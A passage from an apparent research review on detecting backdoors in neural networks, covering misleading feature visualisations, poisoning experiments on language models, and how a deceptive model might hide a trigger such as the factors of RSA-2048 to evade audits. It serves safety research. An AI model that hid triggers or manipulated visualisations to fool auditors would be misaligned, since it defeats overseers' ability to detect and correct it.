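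Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than to those from a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network handles natural images, and recommend using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. The check covered one network and one visualisation method. The result is also less of a problem for an auditor looking for an off-distribution feature, since the network may not process a planted trigger like an ordinary photograph either.

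Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations mislead an auditor while its ordinary behaviour hardly changes. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows the same.

### Do the limits apply to faults learned by accident?

Most of these results concern the worst case or an attacker who designs the trojan to escape detection. A network that learns by accident to associate forks with cicadas has no secret key, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a signature checker. The theorems are therefore much less informative about accidental faults, and a search that finds no such fault may be better evidence of its absence than they imply.

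Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a similar result for trojans that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data. This attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large, the trojaned models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret set of weights, neither the trojaned models nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists. The trojaned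 models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

The same argument should apply to an accidental fault learned from labelled data, but the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor whose search found nothing does not have. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose examples, with the planted reply already known. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed.

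### Which case would a deceptive model resemble?

A deceptive model might hide its trigger as a deliberate attacker would, because training would penalise it for misbehaving too early. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that such a model would look for signs that nobody can modify it any more. It might wait for something very hard to compute during training, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a search would have to factor the number to find the trigger, much as a digital signature is easy to check but hard to forge. The model might also misbehave at random some of the time, in which case there would be no trigger to find.

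Ordinary training, by contrast, involves no secret key and no deliberate effort to hide anything. ARC, the research group behind the detection game, adds in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that developers can observe the whole training process. In ARC's own obfuscated example, a defender with the attacker's key could easily recognise the trigger, and training records might help in a similar way. ARC thinks that exact construction is unlikely to arise in training, but notes that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to researchers.

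The defence that works in the game may not work on a deceptive model, because the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation rather than being chosen at random. New models trained on the deceptive model's answers might also become deceptive for the same reasons. Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in methods that could recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training.

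The difficulty of finding a trigger also depends on when the model would act. A model that misbehaves in everyday use must be responding to a cue that occurs there, such as a customer's live database, and an auditor can include such cues in realistic tests. A model triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048 could pass all of those tests, but it would do no harm until somebody gave it the factors.
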